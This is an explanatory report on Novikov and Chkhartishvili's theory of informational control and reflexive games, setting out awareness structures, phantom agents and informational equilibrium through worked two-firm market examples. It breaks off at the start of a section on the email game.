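# Informational Control and Reflexive Games: The Moscow Theory of Steering Agents Through Their Beliefs

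## What is informational control, and who developed the theory?

Informational control is a way for one party, called the principal, to steer people, firms or other decision-makers by changing what they believe, while leaving their options and rewards unchanged. Dmitry Novikov and Alexander Chkhartishvili, of the Trapeznikov Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, have developed a mathematical theory of it since the early 2000s. The theory centres on reflexive games, in which each participant acts on its beliefs about the facts, about the other participants' beliefs, and so on.

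A single firm can show the basic effect. Suppose it makes a good at no cost and sells it at a price of θ − x, where x is the quantity it produces and θ is the strength of demand. Its profit, (θ − x)x, is largest at x = θ/2. True demand is 12, so a well-informed firm produces 6. Now suppose a ministry that wants less of the good on the market publishes a demand forecast of 6, and the firm believes it. The firm produces 3. Nobody has changed its price schedule, its costs or anyone's pay. It still maximises profit, but based on a false belief about demand. It will also see a price of 9 where it expected 3, and much of the theory concerns what happens after such a surprise.

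The quantity θ is what the theory calls the state of nature: an uncertain fact on which the results of everyone's choices depend.

### The notions from game theory

An agent is a party that chooses its own action to serve its own goal. In the example, the agent is the firm and the action is its output. The payoff measures how well an outcome serves the agent, and here it is profit. Game theory deals with agents whose payoffs depend on one another's actions, so the example needs a second firm. The price is now θ − x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' outputs. Firm 1's best response, the action that gives it the highest payoff given what firm 2 does, is (θ − x₂)/2, and firm 2's is (θ − x₁)/2.

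A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its action alone. With θ = 12, the two firms are in equilibrium when each produces 4, since the best response to 4 is (12 − 4)/2 = 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

This result rests on the strong assumption that the level of demand is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Firm 1 will choose 4 only if it expects firm 2 to choose 4. It has reason to expect that only if it thinks firm 2 also believes demand is 12, thinks firm 2 believes that firm 1 believes this too, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis defined common knowledge rigorously in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave it a formal model in 1976. In *Reflexive models of decision-making*, Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2004) start from the premise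 that most equilibrium concepts in game theory need the parameters of the game to be common knowledge, while real agents generally hold different beliefs about each other's beliefs.

The assumption is easy to break. Suppose both firms know that demand is 12, but somebody persuades firm 1 that firm 2 believes the forecast of 6 and thinks firm 1 believes it too. Two firms that both believed in a demand of 6 would produce 2 each, so firm 1 expects firm 2 to produce 2, and its best response is (12 − 2)/2 = 5. Firm 2, unaware of this, produces 4. Total output rises from 8 to 9, the price falls from 4 to 3, and firm 1 earns 15 instead of 16. Firm 1 knew the true demand and was misled only about firm 2's beliefs. The Moscow theory adds this kind of influence, through beliefs about beliefs, to the simple case of the forecast.

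Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014), in *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion*, define a game by five things: the agents, their preferences, the actions open to them, the order of moves, and awareness, meaning the information about essential parameters that agents have when they choose. Ordinary game theory usually assumes that this information is common knowledge. A reflexive game treats awareness as a separate component, represented by a tree of beliefs called the awareness structure. When the state of nature is common knowledge, the solution of a reflexive game coincides with the Nash equilibrium, so reflexive games generalise ordinary ones.

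### Where informational control stands among the types of control

Once awareness is a separate component of the game, a principal can act on it separately. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, describes an organisation by six components: its staff, its structure, the actions it allows, its members' preferences, their awareness, and the order in which things happen. He classifies control by the component that the principal changes. Order doesn't get its own type because in game models it reduces to the other components, which leaves five types. The right-hand column gives examples from the market above, with demand at 12.

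| Type of control | What the principal changes | In the example market |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Who takes part | A second firm enters; total output rises from 6 to 8 |
| Structure | Who is subordinate to whom | Both firms come under one owner; total output falls from 8 to 6 |
| Institutional | Which actions are allowed | A single firm faces a cap of 3 |
| Motivational (incentives) | Payoffs | A single firm pays a tax of 6 per unit and produces 3 |
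| Informational | Beliefs | A single firm reads a forecast of 6 and produces 3 |

The bottom two rows show how informational control differs from incentives. Under the tax the firm's profit is (12 − x − 6)x, and under the false forecast the firm thinks its profit is (6 − x)x. These are the same function, so the firm chooses the same output in both cases and expects to earn 9. Under the tax it does earn 9, but under the forecast it earns 27 and finds out that its picture of the market was wrong. An incentive works even on a fully informed agent for as long as the principal keeps it in place, while a false belief works only for as long as the agent holds it. However, a principal with no power to tax can still publish a forecast.

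The types of control also differ in what they cost the principal. To bring a well-informed firm from 6 down to 3 with a bonus, the principal has to cover the profit the firm gives up, 36 − 27 = 9. In a 2004 monograph on institutional control, Novikov compared this cost with the "price of prohibition", the least it costs to impose a constraint that rules out the actions the agent would prefer. He showed that prohibition is at least as efficient as incentives if, for every action, it costs no more than inducing that action would. In the example, a cap of 3 is worth having if the principal can enforce it for less than 9. Informational control also has a cost, that of getting the agents to hold the required beliefs, and the theory allows for it in the principal's goal.

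Novikov calls institutional control the harshest of these instruments, motivational control softer, and informational control the softest and least studied. The ranking is by compulsion, so a soft instrument can still be dishonest. The ministry's forecast compels nobody, but it is a lie. Informational control doesn't require lying, though. A principal who tells an overly pessimistic firm the true state of demand is also steering it through its beliefs.

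With staff and structure fixed, a control formally consists of the set of allowed actions, the payoffs, and the agents' awareness. Each combination of the three produces a game among the agents, and the principal looks for the combination whose game has the solutions that best serve its goal. Economists outside Russia also study most of these instruments, but in separate fields with their own literatures, such as contract theory for incentives, the theory of delegation for limits on action, and information design for beliefs. Novikov counts treating them in a single scheme among his school's main advantages.

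### From Lefebvre and Burkov to the 2003 monograph

The theory has two Soviet ancestors, which began independently of each other in the 1960s.

The theory's vocabulary comes from Vladimir Lefebvre, a psychologist and mathematician whose ideas took shape in the Moscow methodological circle, a group of philosophers and systems thinkers. "Reflexion", from the Latin for "bent back", is thinking about thinking, whether one's own or someone else's. Lefebvre introduced the term "reflexive games" in 1965 for conflicts in which each side forms a picture of the other, including how the other pictures it. By reflexive control he meant, roughly, giving an opponent grounds that will lead him, by his own reasoning, to the decision one wants. The idea has obvious military appeal. Chatikul (1986), in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, presented it to American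 readers as a new method of exerting influence that had recently caught the interest of Western students of the Soviet Union.

Novikov and Chkhartishvili argue that Lefebvre's work lacked the means to predict what agents would do. In their 2014 survey they describe his publications as qualitative discussions that offered no general solution concept, that is, no rule for saying which actions the participants will end up taking. Novikov adds that the models were algebraic and contained neither payoff functions nor an equilibrium. A principal needs payoffs to work out what an agent would do given a belief, and a solution concept to work out what several such agents would do together. Without these, the principal cannot compare one message with another. Novikov and Chkhartishvili set out to fill this gap themselves, which is some reason for caution about their criticisms, although Novikov also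 acknowledges that Lefebvre's paper on the logic of reflexive games came out two years before John Harsanyi's, which founded the standard Western treatment of games with incomplete information.

The theory's other source made extensive use of payoffs. In 1969 Vladimir Burkov, at the Institute of Control Sciences, introduced the concept of an active system. Control theory had developed around objects without goals, such as boilers and aircraft, but Burkov's "active elements" have goals of their own and may, for instance, send the planners false figures. He formulated his "fair play principle" to address this problem. He and his colleagues went on to develop a theory of plans, bonuses and resource allocation inside organisations. It developed in parallel with mechanism design, the Western theory of how to write rules for participants with private goals and private information, and for a long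 time the two groups did not cite each other. From the early 2000s Novikov broadened Burkov's theory into a "theory of control in organizations", with a founding monograph in 2005. The five types of control belong to that framework.

The two lines of research came together in 2003, when Novikov and Chkhartishvili published the Russian monograph *Reflexive Games*. They turned Lefebvre's subject into games with payoffs and defined a solution, the informational equilibrium, in which each agent chooses its best response to what it expects the others to do. They placed their approach between two existing ones. Harsanyi had dealt with differences in information by assuming that the probabilities of the various "types" of agent are common knowledge. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a space general enough to hold every possible hierarchy of beliefs, but Novikov and Chkhartishvili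 think it too cumbersome for posing and solving particular problems.

The 2003 book posed the principal's problem of choosing the most favourable beliefs. Novikov and Chkhartishvili later took up whether agents keep such beliefs in the light of experience, formulating conditions for the stability of the equilibrium in their 2004 review and devoting a paper to the subject in 2005. Their book *Reflexion and Control: Mathematical Models* (2014) presented the results in English and ends with a chapter of applied models in 26 sections, from insurance and product advertising to corruption and the control of mobs. In the original theory, each agent is certain of a single value for the state of nature and for each belief it ascribes to others. Since 2008, members of the school have been extending the theory to agents who consider several possibilities and to agents who do not know who else is taking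 part.

The fullest recent account is Novikov's 2026 survey, which compares sixty years of the Moscow school with sixty years of mechanism design. Novikov leads the school he is assessing. He scores the two traditions out of ten, based on what he describes as his own expert judgement, and rates his school ahead on informational control. He also states that he made active use of large language models to collect and systematise information, lay out the text, and generate figures and tables. Readers can check his theorems against the original papers, but his judgements of the school's originality and standing are harder to test. The 2014 survey and book do not provide an independent check, because he co-wrote both. His judgements deserve more weight when they go against his interest. He reports that the applications are documented mainly by the school itself, with almost no third-party assessment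 of their effect, and that he found no references to the school's translated books in the core mechanism design literature.

### Two traps in the vocabulary

"Informational structure" and "awareness structure" both mean the tree of beliefs and beliefs about beliefs, and Novikov and Chkhartishvili say the terms are synonyms. The preferred term changed over time. For example, Chkhartishvili's *Reflexive games: informational structure transformation* appeared in English in 2010, and the 2014 survey cites that version with "awareness structure" in the title.

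It is more troublesome when one term covers two things. In their 2014 survey, Novikov and Chkhartishvili distinguish informational reflexion, which is thinking about what others know, from strategic reflexion, which is thinking about how others decide. Strategic reflexion arises even when everybody knows all the facts. In a well-known experiment, players name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Someone who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, names 33. Someone who expects the others to name 33 names 22. These players have the same information but reason to different depths. Novikov and Chkhartishvili pair informational control with informational reflexion and reserve "reflexive control" for the strategic kind, where the principal chooses how many agents reason to each depth. The English book makes the same division.

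Novikov's 2026 survey lists reflexive control, a message to an agent about its opponents' beliefs, as one kind of informational control. Others are informational regulation, which is a message about the state of nature, and the "active forecast". In the market above, the ministry's false forecast is informational regulation, and the rumour that firm 2 believed it is reflexive control. The 2003 monograph had used "reflexive control" for the choice of the whole awareness structure, and Lefebvre had used it even more broadly. The rest of this report follows the 2026 survey and uses the term to mean influence on what an agent believes about the beliefs of others.

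## How are beliefs about other agents' beliefs written down?

The ministry's forecast changed what a firm believed about demand, while the rumour changed what firm 1 believed about firm 2's belief. Novikov and Chkhartishvili distinguish such cases with a notation called the awareness structure.

### The tree

Number the agents from 1 to n, and let Θ be the set of values that the state of nature might take. In the basic theory Θ and the list of agents are common knowledge. An agent can be wrong about which value is the true one, but not about which values are possible or who is taking part. The notation then goes down level by level:

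- θᵢ is what agent i believes about the state of nature.
- θᵢⱼ is what agent i believes that agent j believes.
- θᵢⱼₖ is what agent i believes that agent j believes about agent k's belief.

The levels continue without end. Each new index identifies the agent whose belief the previous agent is considering, and each entry is a single value from Θ. In the rumour example, where true demand is 12, firm 1 has θ₁ = 12, θ₁₂ = 6, θ₁₂₁ = 6, and 6 at every deeper level. Firm 2 has 12 at every level.

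The entries whose index begins with i form agent i's awareness structure, Iᵢ. The structure of the whole game, I, is the collection of these. It can be drawn as a tree in which every node has a branch for each agent.

No agent has access to the whole tree. When firm 1 decides how much to produce, it can use all its own beliefs, including θ₁₂, its estimate of firm 2's belief, but not firm 2's actual belief θ₂. It therefore can't work out by reasoning alone whether θ₁₂ differs from θ₂. Only an outside observer, such as the analyst or the person who started the rumour, has both values to compare.

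### The self-awareness axiom

So far, an agent could be wrong about its own beliefs. A manager might expect demand of 6 while believing that he expects 12. Novikov and Chkhartishvili rule this out with the self-awareness axiom, θᵢᵢ = θᵢ, which means that an agent is always right about its own beliefs. Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili (2018) state a more general form in *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making*. If the same agent appears twice in a row anywhere in an index, one of the two can be dropped. So θ₁₂₂₁ = θ₁₂₁, and firm 1 cannot believe that firm 2 is wrong about its own beliefs. Agents can still be wrong about demand and about each other.

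The axiom also reduces the number of different entries in the tree. With three agents, the first four levels have 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 entries without it and 3 + 6 + 12 + 24 = 45 different ones with it.

### Phantom agents

The entries that begin with 12 form a complete awareness structure, I₁₂, with a belief about demand, a belief about firm 1's belief, and so on. Novikov and Chkhartishvili treat every such structure as an agent. Agent 12, which they call a phantom agent, is firm 2 as firm 1 imagines it. A real agent's index is a single number, while a phantom's is longer and ends with the number of the real agent it represents. Phantom 12 has beliefs about its own rival, phantom 121, which is firm 1 as phantom 12 imagines it.

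Phantoms sell nothing, but they affect what real agents do. In the rumour example, firm 1 overproduces because of what it expects phantom 12 to do.

### From an infinite tree to a finite graph

An infinite tree of beliefs can be used in calculations only if it repeats itself. Cutting it off at some level doesn't work, because the agents at the bottom would have no beliefs about their rivals and so no basis for choosing an action. Deep levels can also matter, as in the "email game" that Novikov cites from Western game theory, where knowledge to any finite depth leads to a different outcome from common knowledge.

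Many trees contain repeated subtrees. In the rumour example, phantom 1212 is an image of firm 2, just as phantom 12 is, and it has the same beliefs at every level. They are the same agent, so one can drop 1212 and everything below it. Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2004), in *Прикладные модели информационного управления* ("Applied Models of Informational Control"), define the complexity of an awareness structure as the number of different subtrees in it, which is also the number of different agents, real and phantom. The rumour example has complexity 5, with agents 1, 2, 12, 121 and 21. Phantom 21 and the real firm 1 both believe that demand is 12, but they are different agents because only phantom 21 expects firm 2 to believe this too.

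The theory predicts actions only for structures of finite complexity. A structure has infinite complexity if new beliefs keep appearing at deeper levels, for instance if θ₁ is 12, θ₁₂ is 11, θ₁₂₁ is 10½, and every further level has a new number. People are unlikely to hold such beliefs. Novikov and Chkhartishvili wrote in 2004 that people rarely reflect beyond the second or third level, though they acknowledged that there were no rigorous results on this. A structure can have finite complexity even if its beliefs never become constant. If firm 1's entries repeat the sequence 12, 12, 6, 6 forever, its subtree contains only four different agents, but none of them takes anything about demand to be common knowledge.

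When complexity is finite, a graph can replace the tree. Its vertices are the different agents. An arrow runs to each agent from every agent it pictures, so a game with n agents has n − 1 arrows into each vertex. For example, 1 ← 2 means that firm 1 sees firm 2 as it really is. A double arrow means that each sees the other as it really is.

The table shows six cases for two firms when true demand is 12. In each case, anyone who believes demand is 6 got that figure from the ministry's forecast.

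| Situation | θ₁, θ₁₂, θ₁₂₁, … | θ₂, θ₂₁, θ₂₁₂, … | Graph | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is common knowledge | 12, 12, 12, … | 12, 12, 12, … | 1 ↔ 2 | 2 |
| The firms openly disagree | 12, 6, 12, … | 6, 12, 6, … | 1 ↔ 2 | 2 |
| Firm 2 is wrong and firm 1 knows it | 12, 6, 6, … | 6, 6, 6, … | 1 ← 2 ↔ 21 | 3 |
| Firm 2 is wrong and firm 1 has no idea | 12, 12, 12, … | 6, 6, 6, … | 1 ↔ 12 and 2 ↔ 21 | 4 |
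| Both are right about demand; firm 1 has heard the rumour | 12, 6, 6, … | 12, 12, 12, … | 1 ← 12 ↔ 121 and 2 ↔ 21 | 5 |
| Both are right about demand; each has heard the rumour about the other | 12, 6, 6, … | 12, 6, 6, … | 1 ← 12 ↔ 21 → 2 | 4 |

Under common knowledge, the graph has no phantoms. The graph is the same when the firms openly disagree about demand, because each is right about what the other believes. Novikov and Chkhartishvili call this second case asymmetric common knowledge. To tell the two cases apart, one has to write each agent's belief about θ at its vertex.

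When firm 2 is wrong about demand, the graph depends on whether firm 1 has noticed. If it has, firm 1 pictures the real firm 2, while firm 2 pictures a phantom rival that shares its error. If it hasn't, the graph splits into two disconnected parts, and each firm is in effect playing against a phantom. Each firm then thinks its own view of demand is common knowledge, which the 2004 monograph calls subjective common knowledge.

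The last two rows show how both firms can be right about demand and still misjudge each other. When both have heard the rumour, each expects a rival who believes demand is 6 and thinks everyone else believes it too. The graph needs only two phantoms, because the deluded firm 2 that firm 1 imagines and the deluded firm 1 that firm 2 imagines each expect to face the other.

Drawing these graphs doesn't require knowing anyone's payoffs. Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014), in *Graph of a Reflexive Game and Bélles-léttres*, draw them for novels and films. In Chen Kaige's film *The Emperor and the Assassin*, an assassin comes to the emperor posing as an ambassador. The emperor knows he is an assassin, and the assassin knows that the emperor knows. With the emperor as agent 1 and the assassin as agent 2, the graph is 2 ← 1 ← 12 ← 121 ↔ 1212. Phantom 12 is the assassin as the emperor imagines him.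 This phantom thinks he is dealing with 121, a trusting emperor who takes him for 1212, a genuine ambassador. The real emperor knows that phantom 12 is an assassin, but the real assassin knows what the real emperor thinks. Novikov and Chkhartishvili remark that plots this deep are rare.

### Why each entry is a single value

Another literary example doesn't fit the notation. In Coventry Patmore's epigram *The Kiss*, a lady pretends to be asleep while an admirer kisses her. She isn't sure whether he is fooled or only believes that she thinks he is. Novikov and Chkhartishvili give her two incoming arrows, one from each possible version of the admirer, although a graph with two agents should have only one arrow into each vertex. Structures with a single value at every node, which the school calls "point-type", can't represent doubt.

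This restriction is needed because beliefs with probabilities quickly become unwieldy. Suppose demand can only be 6 or 12. With point beliefs, θ₁ has two possible values and the pair θ₁, θ₁₂ has four. If firm 1 may be unsure, its belief about demand is the probability it gives to 12, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Its belief about firm 2 is then a probability distribution over pairs of a demand level and a probability that firm 2 might hold. At the next level, its belief is a distribution over combinations that include such distributions.

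Treating a belief as certain is sometimes a harmless simplification. Because profit is linear in θ, a firm that thinks θ is equally likely to be 6 or 12 produces the same amount as a firm that is certain it is 9, provided both expect the same output from their rival on average. But if θ turns out to be 6 or 12, the certain firm learns that it was wrong, while the unsure firm learns only which of its two possibilities was true.

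### Between Harsanyi and Mertens–Zamir

Game theorists call Harsanyi's commonly known probabilities of types the common prior. Every agent starts from this prior, learns its own type (its information and beliefs), and updates by Bayes' rule. Harsanyi acknowledged that assuming a common prior is restrictive. According to the abstract of *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, his method applies if the players' subjective probabilities satisfy "a certain mutual-consistency requirement".

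That requirement excludes most of the cases in the table. Suppose the firms that openly disagree have a common prior, and demand must be 6 or 12. Firm 1 is certain that demand is 12, so the prior must assign zero probability to their pair of types occurring with a demand of 6. Firm 2 is certain that demand is 6, so the prior must also assign zero probability to the pair occurring with a demand of 12. The prior therefore assigns the pair zero probability. The same argument applies to every false belief in the table. An agent that starts from a common prior can become certain of something false only in a situation to which the prior assigned zero probability, so a theory of agents who are certain and wrong cannot assume a common prior.

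Mertens and Zamir's space can represent such agents. A type in this space is a probability distribution over states of nature and the other agents' types, and different agents' distributions need not agree. Novikov and Chkhartishvili also let agents disagree, but they do not use probabilities, and when predicting actions they exclude structures of infinite complexity.

In his lecture slides *Теория рефлексивных игр* ("Theory of Reflexive Games"), Novikov arranges the literature by depth, with Nash at 1, Harsanyi at 2, Mertens and Zamir at the far end and reflexive games covering the range. This understates the depth of Harsanyi's games, because his types include beliefs about other agents' types, and hence beliefs of every order. But the common prior keeps the players in his games from disagreeing in the way the two firms do.

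### A special case of Bayesian games?

Chkhartishvili's *Bayes–Nash Equilibrium* (2003) worked out the link between point-type structures and Bayesian games. In Novikov's account, each distinct agent in the structure becomes a type with degenerate beliefs, meaning that it assigns probability 1 to one value of θ and one type of each other player.

The case in which firm 2 is wrong and firm 1 knows it becomes a game with three types. Firm 1 can be of type 1 or type 21, and firm 2 has only type 2. Type 1 is certain that demand is 12 and that it faces type 2. Type 2 is certain that demand is 6 and that it faces type 21, which is certain that demand is 6 and that it faces type 2. These beliefs do not come from a common prior, and type 21 is a phantom, a type that no real firm has. The condition for an informational equilibrium is then the same as for a Bayesian equilibrium in which nobody randomises,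 provided that identical agents act alike.

An economist can therefore object that reflexive games are nothing new, only Bayesian games without a common prior and with unusually simple beliefs. Novikov concedes that point-type games "remain within the Bayesian formalism", but defends them because this part of the formalism yields tractable models and explicit solutions. He considers the hypergame the closest relative of the point-type game. It also uses definite beliefs without probabilities, but in a hypergame with finitely many levels every chain of beliefs ends in supposed common knowledge, so such a game cannot represent the endless 12, 12, 6, 6 pattern.

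Good evidence supports the claim about tractability. A structure of complexity 3 has an infinite tree but leads to at most three equations in three unknown actions. *The incentive-targeting problem in a reflexive game with a point-type awareness structure* (Petrov and Chkhartishvili, 2024) gives explicit formulas for games in which each agent's best response is linear in the others' actions. Novikov writes the solution for one such class as x = (E − βG)⁻¹θ, where θ lists the agents' beliefs, β measures how strongly they influence one another, the matrix G encodes the awareness structure, and E is the identity matrix. The two-firm market belongs to this class, with β = −½ and each firm's θ halved.

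Still, the calculation is easy because there are finitely many types and each is certain. An economist who wrote down the same three types would solve the same three equations. The notation is more useful to a principal, because the tree shows which beliefs it could try to change and the graph shows which agents would then be wrong about whom. For example, a forecast that only firm 2 hears and believes changes θ₂, and a rumour about firm 2 changes θ₁₂.

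## What do agents do when they act on such beliefs?

The awareness structure describes what everyone believes, but not how much the firms will produce. *Information Equilibrium* (Novikov and Chkhartishvili, 2003) introduced the informational equilibrium to determine their output.

### The three conditions

An informational equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each real agent and each phantom, that meets three conditions:

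1. The awareness structure has finite complexity, so the game has a finite number of different agents.
2. Agents with identical awareness structures choose identical actions.
3. Every agent, real or phantom, chooses a best response to the actions it expects from the others.

The third condition has a formula, given here in slightly simplified notation:

xₛᵢ ∈ Arg max fᵢ(θₛᵢ, xₛᵢ₁, …, y, …, xₛᵢₙ), over all y in Xᵢ

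- s is a sequence of agents' numbers, and it may be empty. If it is empty, si is the real agent i. If s is 1 and i is 2, si is phantom 12, firm 2 as firm 1 imagines it.
- xₛᵢ is the action that agent si chooses.
- fᵢ is agent i's payoff function. Every image of agent i has the same one, so nobody is wrong about anyone's goals, only about θ and about beliefs.
- θₛᵢ is agent si's belief about the state of nature, taken from the tree.
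- xₛᵢ₁, …, xₛᵢₙ are the actions that agent si expects from the others.
- y, in the i-th place, is any action from Xᵢ, the set of actions open to agent i.
- Arg max is the set of values of y that give the highest payoff. The formula has ∈ and not = because several actions may be equally good.

For firm 1 in the market, the formula gives x₁ = (θ₁ − x₁₂)/2. Firm 2's real output x₂ doesn't appear in the formula and affects only firm 1's earnings.

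The second condition matters when a game has several solutions. Suppose that two firms each choose a plug design, A or B, and make money only if their choices match. Without the second condition, firm 1 could choose A, expecting phantom 12 to choose A and phantom 12 to expect the same of firm 1, while firm 2 and all its phantoms chose B. Everyone would be responding optimally to what they expected, but the plugs wouldn't fit. The second condition rules this out under common knowledge, because phantom 12 then has the same awareness as the real firm 2 and so has to act like it. This is a strong assumption, because firm 1 can't work out from its beliefs about θ which plug firm 2 will pick, and the theory assumes that it guesses right.

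By the same step, informational equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium under common knowledge. If every entry in the tree is the true θ, every image of agent i has the same awareness as the real agent i, so by the second condition they all choose the same action, xᵢ. The third condition then requires each xᵢ to be a best response to the real actions of the others, so the actions form a Nash equilibrium.

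### The two-firm market

In the market, each firm's payoff is (θ − x₁ − x₂)xᵢ and true demand is 12. One finds the equilibrium by starting with the phantom agents who believe some value of θ is common knowledge. They play a Nash equilibrium, each producing a third of that value, which is 4 if they believe demand is 12 and 2 if they believe it is 6. The agents who imagine these phantoms then choose their best responses. The table gives the results for the six situations graphed earlier.

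| Situation | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is common knowledge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| The firms openly disagree | 6 | 0 | 6 | 36 and 0 |
| Firm 2 is wrong and firm 1 knows it | 5 | 2 | 5 | 25 and 10 |
| Firm 2 is wrong and firm 1 has no idea | 4 | 2 | 6 | 24 and 12 |
| Both are right about demand; firm 1 has heard the rumour | 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 and 12 |
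| Both are right about demand; each has heard the rumour about the other | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 and 10 |

When firm 2 believes 6 is common knowledge, it produces 2 regardless of what firm 1 knows. Firm 1 produces 4 if it hasn't noticed firm 2's error and 5 if it has. Noticing the error raises firm 1's profit by 1 and lowers firm 2's by a further 2.

When the firms openly disagree, firm 2 does worse still. It believes that demand is 6 and knows that firm 1 believes it is 12. It therefore expects firm 1 to produce enough to drive the price to zero, so it stays out of the market. Firm 2 makes the same error in all three cases, but its output and profit depend on what it thinks firm 1 believes.

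In the last row both firms know that demand is 12, but each thinks the other believes it is common knowledge that demand is 6. Each therefore expects the other to produce only 2 and produces 5 itself, expecting a price of 5 and a profit of 25. The price is actually 2 and each earns 10, compared with a price of 4 and a profit of 16 if the true demand were common knowledge. As with the one-sided rumour, beliefs about beliefs change the outcome even though neither firm is wrong about demand. Whether the firms would keep these beliefs after seeing a price of 2 is a question of stability.

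To separate the effects of the different levels, one can substitute each best response into the one above it. For beliefs between 6 and 12, this gives

x₁ = θ₁/2 − θ₁₂/4 + θ₁₂₁/8 − θ₁₂₁₂/16 + …

The weights on successive levels of belief alternate in sign, and each is half the size of the one before. If firm 1 thinks that firm 2 is optimistic, it expects a large output from firm 2 and produces less itself. If it thinks that firm 2 considers firm 1 optimistic, it expects firm 2 to produce less and so produces more itself. If θ₁₂ is 6 and every other entry is 12, firm 1 produces 5½. The rumour raises output only to 5, because it also changes the deeper entries, which partly offsets the change in θ₁₂.

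An agent that knows what the others believe can still do worse than agents who are mistaken. In his lecture slides, Novikov gives an example with three firms that have rising costs, xᵢ²/2 for an output of xᵢ, and a demand of either 1 or 2. All three firms believe it is 2. Firm 2 is right about the others' beliefs, and they are right about firm 2's. But firms 1 and 3 each wrongly think the other believes it is common knowledge that demand is 1. The equilibrium outputs are 17/35, 12/35 and 17/35, compared with 14/35 each if the demand of 2 were common knowledge. Firm 2 expects its rivals to produce more than that, so it reduces its own output to limit its loss of profit. If demand is indeed 2, its profit is about 0.18, down from 0.24 under common knowledge, while the two mistaken firms earn about 0.22 each.

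### When an equilibrium exists, and when there are several

Novikov gives a general theorem on existence. An informational equilibrium exists if three things hold:

- The awareness structure has finite complexity.
- Each agent's set of actions is convex and compact, like a closed interval of outputs.
- Each payoff is continuous, and strictly concave in the agent's own action. Strict concavity means that the payoff curve has a single peak and no flat stretches.

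Finite complexity leaves only finitely many best responses to solve for. Under the other two conditions, each best response is unique and changes smoothly with what the agent expects, so standard fixed-point theorems guarantee a solution. The market meets the conditions, since no firm that believes demand is at most 12 would produce more than 6.

A second theorem does not require concavity but applies only to regular belief structures, in which every chain of beliefs ends with phantoms that take something for common knowledge, even if only their disagreement. All six cases in the table are regular, but the endless 12, 12, 6, 6 pattern is not. For regular structures, an informational equilibrium exists if every group of agents would have a Nash equilibrium among themselves, whatever its members believe about θ and whatever fixed actions the other agents take.

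Without such conditions there may be no equilibrium. Novikov's slides include a two-player situation from a card game in which, whatever moves the players make, one of them would rather have switched. If the payoffs are common knowledge and the players can't randomise, there is no Nash equilibrium and so no informational one. Novikov and Chkhartishvili acknowledge that a principal cannot predict the outcome in such cases, and they don't allow it to choose structures that lead to them.

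There may also be too many equilibria. In the two-firm market, each structure has only one, because a change of 1 in the rival's expected output moves a firm's best response by only ½, so the effects of any change die out. Novikov reports that Petrov and Chkhartishvili's network games also have a unique equilibrium when the agents' influence on one another, β, is small enough. Teamwork can have more than one. In their 2004 book, Novikov and Chkhartishvili consider workers who each receive a fixed payment if their joint output reaches a norm, and nothing otherwise.

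Suppose two workers are each willing to do up to 7 units of work for the payment. If everyone knows that the norm is 10, it is an equilibrium for each to do between 3 and 7 units, as long as the total is 10. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium. Now suppose that one worker believes the norm is 9, the other believes it is 10, and both know that they disagree. If both work, one wants the total to be exactly 9 and the other wants exactly 10, and neither is willing to do the whole job alone, so the only equilibrium is that nobody works. Novikov and Chkhartishvili find in general that when beliefs about the norm all differ in this way, either nobody works or one agent does everything. They conclude that a slight change in the awareness structure can change the equilibrium substantially.

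### How many levels of belief matter?

Novikov and Chkhartishvili also ask when adding levels of belief stops making new actions possible. Their answer depends on the game, and their 2004 review offers a solution only "for some cases".

The method starts with the set of actions an agent might take if all the agents' beliefs about θ were common knowledge, whatever those beliefs were. The next set contains the agent's best responses to the others' actions in the first set, again for any belief about θ, and each later set is built the same way from the one before. The rule that produces each set from the previous one is called a reflexive mapping. The sets never shrink, and if they don't grow either, the mapping is stationary. When it is stationary for every agent, a tree of depth two is enough to produce every action that an agent could take in any informational equilibrium. For two-person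 games of this kind, Novikov gives the highest useful rank of reflexion as two. His slides give it as one because they define an agent's rank as one less than the depth of its tree.

The two-firm market has this property. Suppose θ can be anything from 6 to 12. Firms that openly disagree produce (2θ₁ − θ₂)/3 and (2θ₂ − θ₁)/3, so each output can be anything from 0 to 6. A firm's best responses to outputs between 0 and 6 also run from 0 to 6, so no belief at any depth will lead a firm to produce outside this range.

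This bound applies when the agent's own belief about θ can be wrong. If firm 1 knows that demand is 12, beliefs two levels deep can lead it to produce anything from 4 to 6, but no less. To produce 3, it has to think that firm 2 will produce 6. Firm 2 would do this if it believed demand was 12 and firm 1 was openly sticking to 6. That takes a third level of belief, so deeper beliefs can matter more for a well-informed agent than for a misinformed one.

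Novikov and Chkhartishvili's 2004 book also models a military hunt, in which a submarine hides in a strip of sea and a helicopter chooses its search speed. Each side has its own belief about the distance at which detection occurs, and beliefs about the other's belief. The highest useful rank is three for the helicopter and two for the submarine. The submarine's only two equilibrium strategies, whatever it believes, are to stay put and delay detection or to try to break out as early as possible.

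In other games the range of possible actions keeps growing. In one of Novikov's examples, agent 1's best response is θ(1 − x₂) and agent 2's is θx₁, with θ between ½ and 1. Agent 1's action lies between ⅓ and ⅔ when beliefs are open, between ¼ and ⅘ at the next step, and between ⅙ and ⅚ at the step after that. Further steps widen the range towards the whole interval from 0 to 1.

Novikov reports that under a certain condition structures of infinite depth make any admissible action an equilibrium. Suppose, for example, that every action is a best response to some action of the rival for some value of θ. One can then pick any action for agent 1, then a belief and an expected action of agent 2 that justify it, then a belief and an expected action that justify agent 2's, and so on without end. Every agent in the chain reasons correctly, but the theory no longer predicts anything. This is a good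 reason to require finite complexity, the first condition, although this condition sometimes excludes more than it needs to. In the two-firm market, the infinitely complex structure described earlier, with beliefs of 12, 11, 10½ and so on towards 10, still gives firm 1 a single output of about 4.13.

### The email game and the case for deep beliefs

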